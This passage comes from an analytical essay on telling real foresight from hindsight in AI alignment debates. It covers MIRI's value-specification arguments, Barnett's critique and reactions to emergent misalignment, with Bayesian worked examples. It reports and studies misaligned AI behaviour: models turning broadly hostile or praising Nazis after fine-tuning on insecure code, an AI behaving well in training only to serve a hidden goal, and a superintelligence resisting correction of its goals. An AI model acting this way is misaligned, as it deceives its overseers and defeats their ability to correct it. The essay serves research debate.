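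The prior odds are harder to set for an alignment researcher because no large survey covered them in 2021 or 2022. A reader who starts from even odds has to rely much more on the reaction itself, and therefore on rates that nobody has measured.

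## Disputes over whether a framework had expected the result

A survey or a well-dated reaction can show what a researcher expected, but the researcher can still deny that the expectation came from their framework. Critics and defenders of MIRI, the institute of Yudkowsky, Soares and Rob Bensinger, have argued since 2020 about whether language models' grasp of human values contradicts older arguments that alignment is hard. A similar dispute concerns emergent misalignment, the broad hostility that appeared in GPT-4o after training on insecure code. Some say nobody foresaw it, and others say it's just the sort of thing they always expected.

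### Dividing the blame

When a result contradicts what a framework and an auxiliary assumption jointly implied, either may be at fault, and two people can apply Bayes' rule correctly yet disagree about which to blame. Suppose, for illustration, that the result has a 5% chance if framework F and assumption A are both true and a 50% chance otherwise. A supporter is 95% sure of F, a sceptic gives it 30%, and both think A is 60% likely whether or not F is true. After the result, the supporter mostly blames the assumption, since her confidence in A falls to 18% while her confidence in F falls only to 90%. The sceptic mostly blames the framework, because his confidence in F falls to 16% and his confidence in A only to 52%.

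They do agree on how strongly the result counts against F. For both of them, the result was 0.46 times as probable if F is true as if F is false. This ratio depends on how closely A went with F. If A had been 95% likely given F, the ratio would have been about 0.15, much stronger evidence against F. So disputes over whether a result contradicts a framework are largely about what else its supporters believed beforehand.

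Three kinds of evidence can help:

- Earlier texts may derive the expectation from the framework. A text that is merely compatible with the expectation shows much less.
- Other supporters may have reacted in the same way. If only one of them was surprised, the faulty assumption was probably that person's own.
- Supporters may have revised something afterwards. Someone who blames an assumption should be able to name it and say what they now expect instead.

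### GPT-3 and the complexity of value

Yudkowsky's complexity-of-value argument is that no short formula can capture the many things people care about. In his essay "The Hidden Complexity of Wishes", someone asks a genie to get their mother out of a burning building, and the genie throws her out of it. The wisher also wanted her alive and unhurt, but hadn't said so.

In 2020, a commenter on LessWrong wrote that GPT-3 did a lot to invalidate an argument for AI risk, and complained that people were changing their arguments without noticing. The commenter found it easy to imagine a later GPT that understood human values, but didn't claim that GPT-3 did. One person replied that GPT-3 could predict what people wanted only over a step or two, and that this showed nothing about longer plans. Another said that the argument had "never relied on AI being unable to understand human values".

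The commenter answered with a passage from *Superintelligence*, the 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom wrote that an unintelligent agent "might lack the capability to understand or even represent any humanly meaningful value", but that if its makers wait until it is superintelligent, it may resist their attempts to change its goals. He therefore treated a weak AI's lack of understanding as part of the difficulty, and "never" is too strong for his version of the argument. Bostrom was not writing for MIRI, so the passage is only indirect evidence of what MIRI's researchers assumed.

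The defender then distinguished between predicting what people value and acting on it. The commenter replied that a system that can predict what people value can probably supply the reward signal for training another system to act on it. This is their main disagreement, and rereading old texts can't settle it.

In another thread, the person who wrote a post about GPT-3 gave a different form of the defence, arguing that a perfect physical simulation of a person would contain that person's values, but nothing in it would be labelled "values", and the hard part is to find them and point an AI at them. The commenter thought this sounded like another change of argument. They added that machine learning engineers routinely reuse what a network has learned for a new task, so pointing to knowledge inside a network can't be very hard.

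The commenter also predicted that a future GPT would be able to represent human values and would not resist attempts to change its motivations. The defender agreed that it would not resist because, in their view, systems like GPT had no motivations to change. Since both sides expected no resistance, observing none in a later GPT would not show which of them was right.

The Effective Altruism Forum post *Is GPT-3 the death of the paperclip maximizer* prompted a similar reply. A commenter understood the main problem to be that no one had a precise way to make an AI care about human preferences, not that an AI couldn't model them. MIRI's sympathizers evidently knew this distinction well before GPT-4, so they did not invent it to explain GPT-4 away.

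### "Never where we thought the difficulty was"

After GPT-3's release but before GPT-4's, someone from MIRI wrote in a discussion that its researchers also predicted that GPT-3 would readily give acceptable answers to simple ethical questions, and that this was "never where we thought the difficulty of the alignment problem was". The writer suggested that critics ask MIRI for its predictions before claiming that a result refuted its views.

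Another participant partly agreed and was often frustrated by the same misunderstanding, but thought Yudkowsky had made some bad predictions. In one quoted passage, Yudkowsky calls it "a pretty huge ask" for an AI to imitate people so well that it remains smart and good even as part of a large bureaucracy of copies. The participant thought progress in language models had made this claim look much worse than it did in 2018.

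In another passage, Yudkowsky imagines two plans for rescuing his grandmother from a burning house, one of which destroys her music collection. He doubts that an AI describing the plans would know that the music was worth mentioning. The critic thought GPT-3 already understood enough to mention it. They argued that the passage was about what an AI could do while still weak enough to be safe, so saying that a superintelligence would understand didn't answer the criticism.

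The MIRI defender agreed that GPT-3 could handle this example, but read it, "perhaps ahistorically", as about how hard it is to specify exactly what one wants. That is a fair way to restate an argument one still believes, but it is not evidence of what the passage meant when Yudkowsky wrote it. The defender partly acknowledged this with that qualifier.

The critic also complained that nothing seemed to violate MIRI's model "until the end of days". If MIRI expects powerful AI to make plans that it can't explain to people, then each capable system that can explain its plans should count against MIRI's view. It should count only slightly if MIRI was already confident that early systems could explain their plans, but then MIRI should have said so in advance.

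The defender accepted some of this, conceding that they lost "a few Bayes points each day" to people who had predicted steady progress, but thought the losses were small because the defender's own forecasts had been uncertain. They also said they would be surprised if coding assistants improved smoothly until they could program something as complex as Twitter without human help. By the spring of 2026, Greenblatt was reporting that AI systems did months or years of software work when the systems could easily check the results. Whether that meets the defender's description is debatable, but it comes much closer than GPT-3's ethical answers to what the defender had said would be surprising.

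### Barnett's case from the old texts

Matthew Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, made the criticism more precise after GPT-4. His claim was about *value specification*, the problem of producing an explicit function that people can consult to find out how good or bad an outcome is. He warned at the start that he was not claiming MIRI had expected advanced AI to misunderstand human values. An AI might understand values without providing such a function, because it might lie or stay silent. Even a perfect function wouldn't make an AI care about what the function measures.

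Barnett argued that MIRI had thought it hard both to specify values and to make an AI care about them, and that GPT-4 had made specifying values much easier. Anyone can ask GPT-4 whether an outcome is good and get an answer about as reliable as an ordinary person's. He concluded that MIRI should become somewhat more optimistic.

His strongest evidence comes from Soares. In a 2016 paper, Soares wrote that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". In a 2017 talk, he used the scene from *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse orders a broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. Soares said the first difficulty was that Mickey's instructions left out other things Mickey cared about. He then described the critical work as mostly designing a good process for learning values and making sure that the AI really optimizes the result. Soares therefore described both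 of Barnett's problems and treated neither as trivial.

Barnett also quotes the texts that best support the other side. In his essay "The genie knows, but doesn't care", Bensinger wrote that the programmers' flawed instructions would still govern an AI "long after it's become smart enough to fully understand our values". MIRI's technical agenda stated that it isn't enough for a system to be able to figure out its intended goals, noting that people know natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction but use contraceptives anyway.

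The record supports MIRI on the distinction between an AI understanding human values and caring about them. It also supports Barnett's claim that MIRI presented specifying those values as a real problem. It is less clear whether MIRI used "value specification" to mean specification alone or also getting the goal into the AI. Barnett acknowledged in the comments that much depends on this, though he found the broader reading implausible.

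### What Yudkowsky and Bensinger conceded

Yudkowsky replied under Barnett's post that he had never, since 1996, expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting which outcomes people approve of. He wrote that the complexity of human values mattered because it made the unreliable process of instilling preferences even harder. He compared progress on prediction to better ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine. The bearings might be part of such a machine if anyone could build one, but they are no reason to expect that anyone can.

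Barnett answered that Yudkowsky had rebutted a claim Barnett never made. He seems right about the opening of Yudkowsky's reply, which is about what a superintelligence would understand, while Barnett was asking what people could get out of a much weaker system. But Yudkowsky's point about preferences addresses Barnett's conclusion, because if the difficulty lies mostly in instilling values, making them easier to specify helps only a little.

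Yudkowsky also explained that the old texts are ambiguous because nobody had predicted GPT-4, so nobody had phrased them to prevent this misreading. He guaranteed that MIRI would have said yes if someone had asked at the time whether a superintelligence would be good at predicting human text. He is recalling what MIRI expected about a question that he says nobody asked. Such recollections are usually weak evidence, but Bensinger's essay and the technical agenda make this one credible.

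The commenter Gallabytes pressed him on timing, saying Yudkowsky had thought AI would understand human concepts only after it became superintelligent, or very slightly before. Bensinger had already conceded a version of this, writing that he and Yudkowsky "didn't predict" such language ability so early, before AI could match people in general science, and that it was "an update to some of our models of AI".

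An older exchange, from 2010, supports this. Somebody suggested that controlling Earth's destiny was "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English", and Yudkowsky replied, "Well said." Another reader objected that a few decades earlier people would have said the same about playing good chess. The objector seems to have been right, unless one denies that GPT-4 understands sentences.

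Bensinger denied that the mistake about timing has much bearing on alignment. He argued that if someone had told Yudkowsky in 2008 that machines would handle language years before superintelligence, Yudkowsky would not have replied that this solved a major part of the problem. The 2010 remark is also some evidence for this, because someone who thinks that understanding English is nearly enough to control the planet would probably take the news as a warning that time was short.

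The assumption about timing was therefore wrong, though MIRI's claim that caring is the hard part still stands. The assumption mattered because Bostrom's dilemma is at its worst if there is no period in which an AI understands human values but is still too weak to resist correction. GPT-4 is evidence that such a period exists. How much this helps depends on whether anyone can use one system's understanding to shape another's goals.

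### Why the same evidence moved people differently

One defender of MIRI compared asking GPT-4 what is good to phoning a random person and asking them. Both take only a line or two of code, and the phone call obviously doesn't solve alignment. Critics replied that the phone call fails because the person is slower and less intelligent than the AI and lacks the context for its decision, whereas a language model built into the AI might have none of these defects.

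Bensinger's deeper argument was that reality "bites back" against false beliefs but not against bad preferences. An AI with false beliefs about economics or biology will fail at its tasks, so training that rewards success will tend to correct those beliefs. An AI that doesn't care about people may predict the economy just as well as one that does. A critic objected that developers choose what training rewards, so if half the training examples test for decent behaviour, training will penalize indecent behaviour as much as factual errors. Bensinger answered that an AI with some unrelated goal might behave decently in training because it believes this serves that goal, in which case training would not select against the goal.

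Another commenter focused on how much easier it becomes to point to good goals than to bad ones. A better model of the world makes everything in it easier to point to, including goals that nobody wants, so making human values easier to specify doesn't help if competing goals also become easier to specify. On this view, GPT-4's ethical fluency shows that the system models the world well. The one real update the commenter took from the success of language models was that predicting text may be a comparatively simple goal for training to produce.

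Others asked how anyone knows that GPT-4 only predicts human preferences rather than having them. If no experiment could distinguish the two, then "it knows but doesn't care" fits any behaviour. A commenter on MIRI's side offered a test, saying they would update if developers could make language models impossible to jailbreak without relying on separate input and output filters.

Yudkowsky and Bensinger revised some of their views, though not always in the direction Barnett wanted. Yudkowsky wrote that the success of deep learning was a huge update *against* solving alignment, because neural networks are so hard to inspect. He considered the central role of language models in AI a small update in favour, because people might manage to keep readable sentences at the core of a system's thinking. His rejection of Barnett's argument therefore does not mean that his views had not changed.

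The agreement among Yudkowsky, Soares and Bensinger is weaker evidence that the framework had never implied otherwise. Bensinger vouched for the other two's views after working with them for ten years, so the three accounts are far from independent. People who learned the framework only from its texts are more independent. One of them told Yudkowsky that it "sure sounded like" developers would have to specify every little detail of human values.

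*Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* includes a similar complaint about FOOM, the sudden leap through self-improvement. People now say their model merely didn't rule it out. The writer isn't sure whether that's true, but recalls that relying on a careful reading of MIRI's work would have led to bad predictions. This is also a recollection, but it suggests that a framework has failed as a guide if attentive readers would have used it to make the wrong forecast, even if its founders privately expected something else.

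### Emergent misalignment as a reference class

In a forum discussion of emergent misalignment, one commenter wrote that it was exactly the kind of thing he would have predicted five years earlier "as a reference class". He said he had always expected training to generalize in many crazy ways, and that the only safe bet was that developers wouldn't get what they wanted. For example, a model might want to tamper with its own reward, adopt an incomprehensible moral principle or try very hard to predict the next word in some ideal sense.

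Another commenter agreed with this in general but listed what the experiments had added. The misaligned models behaved like cartoon villains rather than like something alien. Their behaviour seemed to come more from recognizable characters learned from the original training text than from a badly chosen reward. The effect also appeared in base models, which have not been trained as assistants. A few examples of secure code seemed to make a misaligned model good again (though *An Emergent Mirage* traced most of such a correction to response length).

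The first commenter conceded that nobody had predicted this specific form of failure. He thought that was the wrong lesson to draw, because the next failure would take another form that researchers would also fail to predict.

A reference-class prediction earns credit, but only for predicting the class. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that his view gave a 95% chance that some strange generalization would appear, spread evenly over 200 possible forms, and a more relaxed view gave it 40%, spread the same way. Emergent misalignment then favours his view by a factor of 95/40, or about 2.4, and any of the other 199 forms would have favoured it by the same factor.

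Now add a theory about learned characters, which gave only a 50% chance that anything strange would happen but put a tenth of this on a stereotypical villain. It gave the actual result a probability of 5%, compared with less than 0.5% for the commenter's view. It therefore gains on his view by a factor of about ten, although it was much less sure that something would go wrong. (Nobody is known to have published such a forecast beforehand, so no actual theory can collect this credit.)

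The commenter's own examples slightly weaken his position. All three are inhuman goals, whereas a model that praises Nazis is behaving like an unpleasant human character. If the examples show where he would have put most of his probability, he would have given that character less than an equal share. His prediction is still well suited to deciding how careful to be, because a developer who expects strange failures will test for them without needing to know which ones.

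People can also change views of this kind without noticing. In another exchange, one participant argued that AI systems had kept to a pleasant persona more consistently than people had feared in 2022, citing Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model that seemed to care about human values far outside its training. They put the update at about one bit, a likelihood ratio of 2. A second participant first objected that none of the core problems had been solved, then agreed that the evidence did count against some views from 2022. They admitted it was hard not to think that "this doesn't change my view, which I actually did have all along". The views that the evidence did refute had gone out of fashion, so they no longer came to mind.

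That exchange didn't settle which side the evidence supported either. A third participant cited GPT-4o and Sydney, the persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, as examples of the strange generalization that had supposedly failed to appear.

### Yudkowsky's reaction in 2025

The paper on emergent misalignment was out by 25 February (Willison, 2025). Clark (2025) quoted Yudkowsky's response to it on 4 March in *Even Eliezer Yudkowsky says this is good news!*, so Yudkowsky must have reacted within about a week. He wrote, "I wouldn't have called this outcome," and thought it was possibly the best AI news of the year so far.

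*On Emergent Misalignment*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, reproduces a longer version of Yudkowsky's reaction, which shows which part of his framework Yudkowsky was revising. He inferred that the model had a single internal distinction between good and evil, and that even secure code was tied to it. He reasoned that if good qualities come bundled together, developers may be able to push AI further before it turns on them. He guessed that this would allow more work in biotechnology, for example. But he said it "doesn't change the final equilibrium", because he expected a superintelligence to separate its abilities from its values.

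His surprise is therefore good evidence that he had expected good behaviour in one area to be less connected to good behaviour in others, at least in current systems. It is weak evidence about his claims about superintelligence, which he had always based on other arguments. He admitted that nobody, including himself, had "a solid scale" for how far one could push AI in the meantime, so his revision, though real, is hard to test.

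Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, was also surprised but called it bad news. He already believed that good behaviour generalizes widely, so the new information for him was that bad behaviour can too, and from an unexpected source. The same result surprised two people in opposite directions because they started from different assumptions, and a count of surprised researchers would not show that difference.

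The result also revived an argument about the orthogonality thesis, which holds that an AI of any intelligence could in principle have almost any goal. Yo Shavit called the result a sign that the thesis describes reality poorly. Kokotajlo replied that this was a straw man, since the thesis was only meant to rebut people who thought a smart enough AI would discover morality by itself. Shavit agreed that the logical claim was trivially true but objected to using it as a guide to what AI systems will be like.

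Both sides could be right. One model whose good qualities occur together can't refute a claim about what is possible, but such a claim doesn't predict anything about that model either. If supporters of the thesis used it to argue that values and abilities would be unrelated in practice, they added an assumption, and this result counts against that assumption.

Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist whom Clark also quotes, saw a similar problem for the older argument that one can't just tell an AI to be good. He said alignment researchers had "talked themselves hoarse" explaining this, yet something like it now seemed to work, "in the current epoch, at any rate". That qualifier leaves open whether it would work on more powerful systems.

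### Telling foresight from hindsight

Two years after GPT-3, Gwern recalled that the usual reaction to the paper had been disappointment, but that half a year later researchers were explaining "how they had predicted it all along", since one only had to extrapolate. He named none of them, so readers can't check their individual claims. Some people had grounds for this claim, because OpenAI's scaling laws had forecast GPT-3's loss. But those laws had not forecast its ability to learn tasks from examples, so extrapolation doesn't fully explain the result.

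Gwern also contrasted GPT-3 with diffusion models, which now generate most AI images. He said diffusion models arrived unexpectedly in 2020, and he hadn't seen anyone even try to explain why people should have expected them to win. GPT-3's success had a simple explanation, so the contrast fits the experiments in which hindsight bias appears once people find an explanation.

Within days of the emergent misalignment result, people on social media were claiming they had expected it. Mowshowitz wrote that most of them were misrepresenting what they had thought before, and that Evans's survey proved it. The survey doesn't quite prove this, because it shows only what its respondents expected, and the people making the claims may not have been among them. When one of them was told about the survey, he said only that he disagreed with the researchers surveyed. Still, if specialists who saw the result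 on a list found it highly surprising, a stranger's claim that it was obvious needs evidence beyond his own word.

The first evidence to look for is a dated text specific enough for someone with a rival view to have disagreed with it. Colin Fraser, who said he had predicted the result and was still surprised, had earlier written that changing some of a model's preferences would disturb others unpredictably. Mowshowitz thought this correct but "not worth that many Bayes points". He was similarly cautious about an April 2024 paper that found that a single direction in a model's internal activity controls whether it refuses requests. The finding is consistent with emergent misalignment, but nobody could have used it to predict that a model would praise Hitler.

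A claimant's wrong forecasts matter too, because someone who makes fifty vague forecasts and quotes the one that came true has shown very little. In 2022 Gwern published a list of forecasts for the next two years, and he has since marked the errors on it. He labelled one error his most important wrong prediction, that large companies would be too afraid of bad publicity to give people direct access to their models.

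What people did before a result can also be evidence of what they expected. Betley's team found emergent misalignment by accident. In an earlier project, they had trained models to write insecure code to see whether the models could describe their own behaviour. When the team asked these models whether they were aligned with human values, the models gave themselves low scores, so the team tested them. Anyone who had confidently expected emergent misalignment could have run the experiment first, since it needed only a small set of examples. Not running it is weak evidence that someone didn't expect the result, because many people lack the time or money, but it is stronger evidence about researchers who fine-tune models for a living.

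If no earlier text exists, the best remaining check is to ask the person claiming to have expected the result to predict the outcome of a variant that nobody has tried. Soon after the paper appeared, Fraser theorized that because OpenAI had trained GPT-4o both to write secure code and to avoid giving dangerous advice, training it to write insecure code might also make it give dangerous advice. He proposed testing this on a model with as little of that earlier training as possible. The effect has since appeared in base models, which has ruled out explanations that depend on earlier training to be good.
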